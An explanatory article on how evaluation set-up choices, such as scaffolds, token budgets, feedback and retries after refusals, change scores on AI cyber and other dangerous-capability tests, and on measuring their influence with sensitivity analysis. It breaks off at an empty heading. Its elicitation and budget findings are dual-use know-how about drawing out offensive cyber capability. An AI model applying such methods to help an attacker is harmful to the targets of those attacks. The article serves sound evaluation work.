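# How set-up choices change the results of AI dangerous-capability evaluations, and how their influence is measured

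## What is being tested, and which settings can change the result?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone develop a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, often before a model's release, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and access. One such institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in November 2023. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among the institute's areas of work, and describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests that rise in difficulty to roughly human-expert level.

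Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what an AI system can do. Other evaluations test how a system tends to behave or whether its refusals and filters withstand attack. "Human uplift" studies, which AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes, measure how much a system helps a malicious person compared with tools such as internet search.

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To attack a server, it needs a program that calls it in a loop, runs its commands on a computer and returns the results. That program is called a scaffold or harness, and the model together with its scaffold and tools is an agent. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, the tools, the wording of the instructions, the length of the run and the scoring rule. Any of these choices is a set-up factor if it can change the score without changing the model's weights (the numbers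 learned in training). A configuration is one complete combination of settings. A low score may therefore result from a weak model or a poor configuration, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

### One run, step by step

A capture-the-flag task, a format from hacking competitions, hides a string of characters (the flag) in a computer system or file with a deliberate weakness. An agent that finds the flag has normally exploited the weakness. AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source program for building such tests. AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents Inspect's general-purpose scaffold. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result.

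The run starts with a prompt. In AISI's example, the prompt casts the model as a capture-the-flag player on a standard Ubuntu machine and gives the format of the flag. The prompt's wording and the task information it contains are separate set-up factors, since an evaluator could withhold the format or add a hint about the weakness. Inspect also adds default instructions, including one to reason before acting, so the model receives a longer prompt than the evaluator wrote.

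The scaffold then sends the prompt to the model. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through the problem before it answers, and temperature controls how random its word choices are. The company that serves the model can also affect the result. Providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and outputs vary even at temperature zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Safeguards also act at this step. If a filter blocks the request, the run measures the filter rather than the model's capability. Inspect has an option to retry after a refusal.

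Next the model issues a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and adds the output to the conversation. The evaluator chooses the tools and sets details such as the time limit on each command and the length at which the scaffold cuts off output.

A growing conversation may fill the context window, which is the most text the model can read at once. Inspect's ReAct agent stops by default when this happens. An evaluator can instead let it drop old messages, or turn on compaction, which shortens the history. AISI documents a summary version of compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the conversation so far, except for the system message and the original task.

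A token budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a whole run can use. Inspect counts all tokens by default, as AISI's *Setting Limits* explains, but an evaluator can choose to count only those the model writes. The two rules give very different totals because the scaffold normally sends the conversation again at every call. An agent that makes 100 calls with a conversation of 50,000 tokens uses 5 million tokens under the default rule, even if it writes very little.

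When the model has a candidate flag, it calls a submit tool. Inspect allows one submission unless the evaluator raises the number, and AISI's example allows three. Allowing more than one means that feedback can also affect the result, because a model whose flag is rejected knows to keep looking. A model that stops using tools without submitting gets a standard message to continue or submit. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the true flag. Other tasks have no answer that a program can check, so a human or a second language model may score them.

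Current settings differ widely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common baseline that AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran on two public cyber benchmarks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used five general benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The paper also uses AISI's own 71 capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range, which is a long simulated attack with 32 milestones. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) covers offensive and defensive security agents, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is a benchmark of end-to-end cybersecurity work.

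| Set-up factor | Examples of settings |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | ReAct loop in Inspect (McFadyen and colleagues; *Beyond Success Rate*) |
| Prompt | Standard instructions, or added requests to reason step by step (Seah and colleagues) |
| Task information | Flag format given (AISI) |
| Tools | Bash and Python, or one of them removed (Seah and colleagues) |
| Temperature | 0.7 as baseline, with variations from 0.55 to 1.15 (Seah and colleagues) |
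| Reasoning effort | High, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, on general benchmarks (McFadyen and colleagues) |
| Token budget | 2.5 or 5 million (Seah and colleagues); 50 million per capture-the-flag run and 100 million on the range (McFadyen and colleagues) |
| Time or cost budget | 30 to 90 minutes, $1 to $10 per task (*CyberGym-E2E*) |
| Compaction | At 130,000 tokens, on general benchmarks (McFadyen and colleagues); at 90% of the context window (*Beyond Success Rate*) |
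| Submissions per run | 1 by default, 3 in the example (AISI); up to 999 on general benchmarks (McFadyen and colleagues) |
| Feedback | Right or wrong after each submission, or a neutral acknowledgement (McFadyen and colleagues); a summary and critique of a failed run before a fresh one (*CyberGym-E2E*) |
| Scorer | Flag found or not; share of 32 milestones reached (McFadyen and colleagues) |

Whether an agent knows its budget is a setting that is easy to miss. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* do not know their cost or token budget, so they cannot ration their effort, whereas an agent with the figure in its prompt could. The term "attempts" is also easy to misread, because in Inspect it means submissions within one run, while Seah and colleagues use it for separate runs from a fresh start.

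### Expected score and run-to-run noise

The same configuration can succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next. For a model *m*, a task *t* and a configuration *c*, the outcome of a single run is

*Y* = *μ*(*m*, *t*, *c*) + *ε*

Here *μ* is the expected score, the average over an unlimited number of runs, and *ε* is run-to-run noise, which averages to zero. The evaluator sees only *Y*, but a set-up factor matters to the extent that changing it changes *μ*.

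On a pass-or-fail task, *μ* is the probability of success *p*, the noise has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the mean of *n* independent runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the agent succeeds half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five runs and 5 points with 100.

Noise of this size is common in capture-the-flag tests. Seah and colleagues ran two models ten times on each of 79 InterCode tasks and found that one model solved 45 of the tasks in some runs but not others, while the other did so on 39. A single run on such a task is therefore little evidence of whether the model can solve it. They also report that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, roughly as expected given that halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in the overall score, but it does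 not help an evaluator who needs to know whether a model can complete one particular attack.

Repeating long runs uses many tokens. AISI's 71 tasks, with five runs each and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens for one model in one configuration. Actual use is lower because a run ends when the agent finds the flag, but the reduction is smallest on the hardest tasks. In the joint exercise, failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, and in the baseline they averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful runs. Testing every combination of ten factors with two settings each would require 1,024 configurations, or 363,520 runs with five runs of each task per configuration.

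### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the capability it has. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives examples: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. AISI's wider research programme also includes further training of the model. Developers and testers use elicitation because a malicious user might do the same, and a test without it could understate what that user would achieve. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

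More elicitation does not always make a measurement better. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommended improving the agent on a development set of tasks, testing it on others, and treating two kinds of failure differently. A spurious failure does not reflect a real limit of the model, so the evaluator may repair it even at test time, by patching the run or counting it as a success. For real failures, the evaluator should make a good-faith effort to improve the agent on the development set, and any that remain in the test then count as failures. The evaluator has to judge which failures are spurious, and one who wants a high or low score has some room to influence the result.

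AISI published its own protocol, a checklist for its research teams, on 16 July 2025. AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study that can reveal faults before the expensive runs begin, and identify a specific type of analysis. It also asks them to watch for differences between development and test tasks, and for data leaking from one to the other. Researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues do not repeat failed ideas. The rest of the checklist covers the craft of elicitation: fixing egregious failures, checking that the agent uses its tools properly, and working through prompting techniques that might raise the score. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms.

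Keeping development and test tasks separate helps evaluators avoid reporting a score inflated by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, each with 100 runs and a true success rate of 50%. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average by chance alone. Fresh runs on fresh tasks remove this bias and also show whether a prompt works only on the tasks used to develop it. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five items for free exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. The guide leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. In capture-the-flag suites, the split can leave few tasks for the final score, since a fifth of 71 tasks is only 14.

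### What a result can claim

The right set-up depends on what the evaluator wants to establish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds of claim. A capability claim is that a system can complete a type of task under strong elicitation. Testing it requires the best scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and if the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound. A controlled comparison is used to claim that one system outperforms another. It requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. A safeguard claim is that a model's protections are sufficient, and testing it requires the strongest credible attack by a stated kind of adversary.

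Comparing models and establishing what one model can do can require different set-ups. A shared harness makes scores comparable but can lack a feature, such as compaction, that one of the models needs. OpenAI acknowledges that tailoring the harness to each system and task would elicit the most capability, but says this is currently impractical. It has a stake in the question because its own models are tested, and it asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of those models through Codex, its own coding agent. The International Network says scoring should always be the same across models, but whether prompts and settings must also be identical depends on the goal.

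Comparing best-of-*k* results (success in any of *k* tries) with single-attempt scores can produce large errors. An agent that solves a task in 10% of independent runs has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs, so a report on the same model could give either figure. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, accepts best-of-*k* results as legitimate upper bounds for risk governance but objects to comparing them with scores from single attempts at a fixed budget.

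Three questions about a model therefore need different experiments. Let *S*(*c*) be the expected score averaged over a set of tasks.

- What does the model do in a typical set-up? The answer is *S*(*c*) for a configuration that resembles ordinary use.
- What can it do at best? The answer is the largest *S*(*c*) among the configurations that a given user could build and afford. A search that tries only some of them yields a lower bound.
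- How far does the answer depend on the set-up? This concerns the spread of *S*(*c*) over all those configurations, and which factors produce it.

Elicitation usually aims to answer the second question, but the International Network points out that a test of typical performance also needs elicitation, to the level its purpose calls for. Neither a typical score nor a best score answers the third question. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which reports AISI's study of the records of agent runs, notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each unit of effort would gain. A controlled comparison in a standard harness might rank two models equal at 30%, even though one stays between 25% and 35% whatever the evaluator changes and the other reaches 80% with a larger budget and a better scaffold.

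## What does it mean for a setting to matter?

When a model's score rises from 30% to 80% as the set-up changes, an evaluator may want to know which settings caused the change. Sensitivity analysis is the branch of statistics for answering such questions. It developed largely around computer simulations, where analysts use it to find which uncertain inputs produce the uncertainty in the output. In an agent evaluation, the inputs are the set-up factors and the output is the expected score.

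Consider an invented example with one model, one task and two factors. The scaffold is either simple or structured, and the token budget is either small or large. The structured scaffold might make the model write a plan and keep notes, which uses up tokens early and pays off only in a long run. Suppose the true solve rates are these:

| | Small budget | Large budget | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
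| Simple scaffold | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Structured scaffold | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

### Changing one factor at a time

The most common method is to start from a baseline configuration and change one factor at a time, restoring each before changing the next. If the baseline is the simple scaffold with the small budget, changing only the scaffold adds nothing and changing only the budget adds 10 points. The evaluator would probably conclude that the budget matters a little and the scaffold not at all. Changing both adds 50 points, but this method never tests that combination.

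How much a setting matters also depends on the baseline. The structured scaffold adds 40 points when the budget is already large, and the large budget adds 50 when the structured scaffold is already in use.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can miss a capability when one change to the set-up helps only in combination with another. Someone who improves the set-up step by step might try the structured scaffold first, see no gain and discard it. After raising the budget, they would report 30% for a model that can reach 70%. Trying the scaffold again with the larger budget would reveal the higher rate, but retesting every discarded idea after every change would take many more runs.

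The problem gets worse with more factors. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced a geometric argument against changing one factor at a time, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) summarise in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If the configurations are points in a cube, with one dimension per factor and the baseline at the centre, the method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every tested point therefore lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of a three-dimensional cube but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. Scaffolds and tools are separate options rather than points along a line, but the coverage is similarly small. With ten factors of two settings each, changing one at a time tests 11 of the 1,024 configurations.

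Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited sensitivity analyses in many disciplines and found that many explored very little of the space of inputs. They suggest several reasons why analysts keep changing one factor at a time. Analysts trust their baseline and don't want to move far from it. Also, when only one factor has changed, any change in the result must come from that factor. The method is safe if the factors' effects add up. It also correctly answers narrower questions, such as what a laboratory with a fixed harness would gain by doubling its token budget.

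Global sensitivity analysis varies all the factors together, so it can measure each factor's effect across the settings of the others.

### Main effects and interactions

A factor's main effect is the change in score when that factor changes, averaged over the settings of the other factors. In the example, the scaffold's main effect is 20 points (from 0.25 to 0.45) and the budget's is 30 points (from 0.20 to 0.50).

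If these effects simply added up, they would predict solve rates of 0.10 and 0.40 for the simple scaffold and 0.30 and 0.60 for the structured one. The actual rates differ from these predictions by 10 points in every configuration. That difference is the interaction. Every rate is therefore a sum of four parts:

*μ*(*A*, *B*) = *μ*₀ + *a*(*A*) + *b*(*B*) + *ab*(*A*, *B*)

Here *A* is the scaffold, *B* is the budget and *μ*₀ is the overall average of 0.35. The scaffold term *a* is −0.10 or +0.10, the budget term *b* is −0.15 or +0.15, and the interaction term *ab* is −0.10 or +0.10. For the structured scaffold with the large budget, the sum is 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.70.

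An interaction can also reverse the direction of an effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested agents on general scientific tasks and found that more time raised their largest model's average score but lowered their smallest model's. Part of the drop came from weak runs that finished only with more time. When opposite effects like these cancel out, a factor can have a main effect near zero and still matter in every configuration.

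### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices express the influence of each factor as a share of variance. The variance of the four rates in the example, with equal weight on each, is 0.0425. The law of total variance splits this figure into two parts for any factor *X*:

Var(*μ*) = Var(E[*μ* | *X*]) + E[Var(*μ* | *X*)]

E[*μ* | *X*] is the average rate at a given setting of *X*, so the first part measures how much these averages differ. The second part is the average variance that remains once *X* is fixed. If *X* is the budget, the averages are 0.20 and 0.50, and their variance is 0.0225. With the small budget, both scaffolds score 0.20, so the remaining variance is 0. With the large budget, they score 0.30 and 0.70, so it is 0.04. The average remaining variance is therefore 0.02, and adding the 0.0225 from the first part gives a total variance of 0.0425.

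The first-order index *F* is the share of variance that comes from a factor alone. The total index *T* also includes every interaction that involves the factor:

*F*(*X*) = Var(E[*μ* | *X*]) / Var(*μ*)

*T*(*X*) = E[Var(*μ* | all factors except *X*)] / Var(*μ*)

Ilya Sobol' developed the first-order index in the early 1990s, and Homma and Saltelli introduced the total index in 1996, according to *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017). *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains the total index as the variance expected to remain when every other input is known. For the scaffold, this is the variance in the rates that remains when the budget is fixed. It averages 0.02, and dividing it by the total variance of 0.0425 gives a total index of 0.47.

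| Source | Variance | Share of variance | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold alone | 0.0100 | 24% | 0.47 |
| Budget alone | 0.0225 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Interaction | 0.0100 | 24% | |

The shares add up to 100% before rounding. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

With ten factors, the full decomposition has 1,023 terms, so analysts usually report only the first-order and total index of each factor. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022) explain how the uses of the two indices differ in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*. The first-order index gives the expected fall in variance from fixing a factor, so it helps to rank factors by importance. The total index shows which factors an analyst can safely ignore, because a total index near zero means that the factor's setting hardly affects the score. A factor with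 a first-order index near zero may still act through interactions. Neither index shows the direction of an effect, so an evaluator still needs the solve rates to see which setting is better.

The formulas assume that the factors vary independently. This is true of a full grid of configurations, but often not of a collection of published results. Suppose every team with a structured scaffold also used a large budget, and every team with a simple scaffold used a small one. The data would contain only the rates 0.20 and 0.70, and each factor on its own would appear to explain 100% of the variance. For factors that vary together, Mohammadi and colleagues describe an alternative called the Shapley effect, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Its shares always add up to 1. In the full two-by-two example, it splits the interaction equally and gives 35% to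 the scaffold and 65% to the budget. But it can't show what would have happened in configurations that nobody ran.

According to *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret, 2016), computing Sobol indices directly takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of evaluations. Analysts of slow simulations therefore often fit a fast emulator first.

### Adding run-to-run noise

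So far the example has used true solve rates, but an evaluator sees only individual runs that pass or fail. Mohammadi and colleagues handle randomness of this kind by treating chance as one more input, which they call the seed variable. The law of total variance then separates the set-up from chance:

Var(*Y*) = Var(*μ*) + E[Var(*Y* | configuration)]

If an evaluator picks one of the four configurations at random and runs it once, the chance of success is 0.35, so the variance of the outcome is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Within a configuration, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at a solve rate of 0.20 and 0.21 at a rate of 0.30 or 0.70, and averages 0.185 across the four. The remaining 0.0425 comes from differences between configurations, so the set-up explains only 19% of the variance in single outcomes. The scaffold alone explains 4%, even though it raises the solve rate by 20 points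 on average and by 40 points with the large budget.

These figures are consistent because a single pass or fail is very noisy. Suppose a factor has two equally weighted settings whose solve rates differ by Δ, and the overall solve rate is 50%. The factor contributes a variance of Δ²/4 and the total variance is 1/4, so the factor's share is Δ². A 10-point difference explains 1% of the variance in outcomes, a 20-point difference 4%, and a 50-point difference only 25%.

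*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 pass-or-fail results from six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, which test safety-related behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities. The scaffold's main effect accounted for about 0.5% of the variance, yet the choice of scaffold changed one model's safety rate on one benchmark by 47.5 points. The main effect is small partly because single outcomes are noisy and partly because it is averaged over 24 pairs of model and benchmark. A change of 47.5 points in one pair moves the overall average by only about 2 points if the other pairs don't change.

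A variance share therefore means little unless the report also describes the scores it was calculated from. In the example, the set-up explains 19% of the variance in single runs, 53% in averages of five runs and 82% in averages of 20, although the solve rates are the same throughout. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variance in score came from repeating the same configuration. That figure is for single runs with a graded score, after they removed runs in which the model made no genuine attempt. Their configurations include the choice of model as well as the set-up.

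Noise can also make the set-up look more important than it is. Observed solve rates vary more than the true rates because each is partly due to chance. With five runs per configuration, chance would add about 0.028 to the variance among the four observed rates in the example. An evaluator who didn't subtract this would overstate the set-up's variance by about two-thirds.

### Settings, weights and scale

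A factor's index depends on which of its settings the evaluator includes. Suppose the evaluator replaces the small budget with a medium one, at which 28% of runs succeed with the simple scaffold and 60% with the structured scaffold. The budget's share falls from 53% to 3%, and the scaffold's rises from 24% to 96%. Comparing 2.5 million tokens with 5 million and comparing 2.5 million with 50 million both test the "token budget", but there's no reason to expect them to give similar indices. When results are collected from different sources, a factor's share can also depend on which results are included. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed leaderboards for general agent benchmarks and repeated its calculation, leaving out one combination of benchmark and scaffold each time. The scaffold's share was among those that changed most in relative terms, because most of the scaffolds appeared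 on only one benchmark.

The variance shares also depend on the weight given to each setting. Equal weights may not suit a test that is meant to represent well-funded attackers. If the large budget gets a weight of 90% in the original example, the scaffold accounts for 73% of the variance, the budget for 18% and the interaction for 8%. This reverses the ranking, though the solve rates are unchanged. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) cites earlier work in which a change in the assumed distributions reordered the inputs of a simulation. It also gives a method for finding which small changes in the weights shift an index most, using existing results rather than new runs. For a grid of configurations, an evaluator can simply recalculate the indices under several plausible sets of weights and see whether the ranking holds.

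The shares also depend on the scale chosen for the score. Statistical models of pass-or-fail data often use log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate. In the example, switching to log-odds changes the shares only a little, to 21% for the scaffold, 57% for the budget and 21% for the interaction. In other cases, the switch can remove an interaction entirely. Suppose two factors each triple the odds of success, starting from a solve rate of 10%. Either one alone raises the rate to 25%, and both together raise it to 50%. The joint gain of 40 percentage points is larger than the two separate gains of 15 points combined, so the factors interact on that scale. They don't interact in log-odds, because each factor adds the same amount with or without the other.

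Log-odds also give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 5% counts for about twice as much as a rise from 40% to 60%. This can be appropriate for a dangerous capability, because an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once at a 1% success rate, and a 64% chance at a 5% rate. Percentage points are easier to interpret, and they still work when an agent fails every run. The log-odds of a zero success rate are minus infinity, so an evaluator who uses them has to adjust the data or fit a statistical model.

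### The range between best and worst

A simpler measure of influence is the range, which is the difference between the scores of a factor's best and worst settings. With two equally weighted settings, the range and the first-order variance contain the same information, but with more settings they can rank factors differently. Suppose one factor has two settings that score 40% and 60%, and another has nine settings that score 50% and one that scores 80%. The second factor has the larger range (30 points against 20) but the smaller variance (0.0081 against 0.0100). The range is more useful for judging what a determined attacker could do, since the attacker would look for the setting that scores 80%, while the variance is more useful for judging how far a typical result depends on the choice of setting.

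The observed range is very sensitive to noise because it uses only the two most extreme results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from a general agent benchmark, once per task. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, but rerunning an unchanged configuration of another model moved its score from 73% to 87%. With so few tasks, chance alone can produce a large range. If four scaffolds all had a 60% chance of success on every task, the best and worst would still differ by about 26 points on average, though the gap would be smaller if the model always solved some tasks and never solved others. There is some evidence of a real difference, because the same scaffold came last for all three models, which would happen by chance about one time in 16.

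Wiedmann and colleagues divide the range, which is the gap between a factor's highest and lowest average scores, by the standard deviation of repeated runs in the same configuration. In the two-by-two example, that standard deviation is √0.185, or 0.43, which gives 0.47 for the scaffold and 0.70 for the budget. The measure shows how large an effect is compared with the variation between runs, but not whether the effect is statistically reliable, which also depends on the number of runs. It shares a weakness of the plain range, because adding more settings cannot narrow the gap and may widen it.

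On most of their tasks, Wiedmann and colleagues got the same ranking of factors from range over noise as from a variance share that adjusts for the other factors. The exception was a task on estimating galaxy distances, where the time budget ranked second of five by range over noise and last by variance share. This is probably because only finished runs receive a score. A longer budget changes which runs finish, and this can shift the simple averages even if the budget has little effect on the score in comparable configurations. The factors ranked second to fifth were also close together, at 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations, so a small change in method was enough to reorder them.

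## How much do token budgets, time limits and repeated attempts matter?

Token budgets take fewer runs to study than most set-up factors, because one long run also shows the result at every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues relied on this in AISI's June 2026 study, which covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment tests six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five general benchmarks under two feedback conditions, with five runs per task in every combination. The general benchmarks are TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The study also uses existing dangerous-capability data from ten models on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on its cyber range, a simulated attack called The Last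 Ones.

Token caps ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, and all runs used compaction. On the general benchmarks, agents could keep submitting answers. They received either a neutral acknowledgement or feedback on whether each answer was correct. With feedback, the run ended at the first correct answer. A run also ended if a second language model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. The cyber agents always received feedback.

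### Reading many budgets from one run

The cumulative success curve shows the score as a function of tokens used. For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be 1 if any of its answers was correct and 0 otherwise, and let *κᵢ* be the number of tokens the run had used when it first gave a correct answer. Over *N* runs, the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *sᵢ* · **1**(*κᵢ* ≤ *t*)

The last factor is 1 if the correct answer came within *t* tokens and 0 if it came later. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for that benchmark *sᵢ* is the run's best score.

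Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a cap of 50 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 2, 8 and 30 million tokens, and two fail. Plotted against the token budget, the success rate is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 8 million and 60% from 30 million up to the cap. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have reported 40%. Separate experiments at 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens, with five runs each, would have taken 15 runs instead of five. The drawback of using the same runs for every point is that a lucky set raises the whole curve.

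The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. METR points out that this holds only if the agent's actions depend on what has already happened in the run, and not on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 5 million exploring, and so score lower at that point than an agent that planned for 5 million. METR says that agents should ideally know their budget and scoring rule, but that it is unclear how large the effect is.

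Two experiments on general tasks give different answers. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 136 short program repairs, with four runs per task in each condition. A hidden cap that left room for about two attempts cut the solve rate from 73.5% to 53.5%. Announcing the cap raised the rate to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length raised it to 60.7%. Telling the model its budget therefore had no detectable benefit over the irrelevant sentence (a difference of −2.8 points, 95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). However, the cap was only about 1,500 tokens, which left the model little to plan.

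Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents a display of their remaining tool calls and advice on how to use them. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three benchmarks, though the advice may have caused some of the gain. Without the display, an agent with 100 searches available used only about 14, so a larger budget would have made little difference to it. Stronger agents aren't necessarily better at judging how much budget they still need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found a correlation of only about 0.35 between this ability and overall strength across five frontier agents.

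A curve from long runs is therefore most reliable when the agent doesn't know its budget. If the agent knows its budget, a few runs under a small cap would show whether the curve is right.

### Gains on general benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues compared their caps with the budgets typical of published evaluations, starting from the top of the range where those budgets varied.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
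|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, with a spread of about 10 points around each average. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, so each problem is worth about 8 points.

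Budgets matter more for software than the small gains on the two benchmarks might suggest. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, without saying whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The results differ mainly because they start from different budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, the typical budget is 16 million tokens, so the whole range from 1 to 10 million lies below it. TerminalBench instead sets time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. The 25% rise starts near the bottom of that range, while the 1.3-point gain starts at the top. The median time limit is only 15 minutes, so more tokens would still help on many TerminalBench tasks at their normal budgets.

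On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger had almost no effect. Nearly every run ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, so hardly any used the extra tokens. A scaffold that made the agents check their work might still raise the score. Extra tokens can also fail to help when the agent uses them. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a general benchmark on organising scattered information, raised one agent's reasoning effort. The agent used 12% more tokens, and its average score changed by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to +0.7).

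There is much less evidence about time limits, because McFadyen and colleagues converted them into tokens and did not vary them separately. A time limit works like a token budget whose size depends on how fast the provider serves the model and how long the tools take to run. Two models given the same 90 minutes may therefore have very different token budgets. Readers often can't check this, because of the 61 published sources on the seven benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit.

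### Gains on cyber tasks

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had already reported large gains from larger budgets on dangerous-capability tests. AISI and the AI security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets: 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

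In AISI's tests, the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens would then add as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but would take ten times as many additional tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few repeats to estimate success rates precisely, and that it cannot fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The gain from a larger budget may also depend on how much the prompt reveals about the target.

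McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap on the capture-the-flag tasks. They measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

A model counts as still improving if *g* is at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is low, because with 71 tasks and five runs of each, two runs that first succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to meet it. The result is good evidence that the models would have scored higher with a larger token cap, but it doesn't show how much higher.

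The Last Ones is an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, and three of five models were still improving at 100 million. By then, the oldest model had levelled off at a low score and the strongest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at a high one.

A single run with a large token budget is affordable. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with the 50-million-token cap, and never more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model and configuration, though an evaluator could spend less by stopping early on tasks whose result is already clear.

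To help choose a budget, Irregular proposed cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high because almost nothing succeeds at small budgets, then falls, and eventually rises as agents spend tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. Attacks are most economical there, but an evaluator who stops at that budget can miss capabilities that appear only at larger ones. Suppose a larger cap raises the success rate from 40% to 45% and the average cost of a run from $4 to $10. Cost per success rises from $10 to about $22, and each additional success costs $120, which an attacker with a valuable target could easily afford.

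### Time horizons

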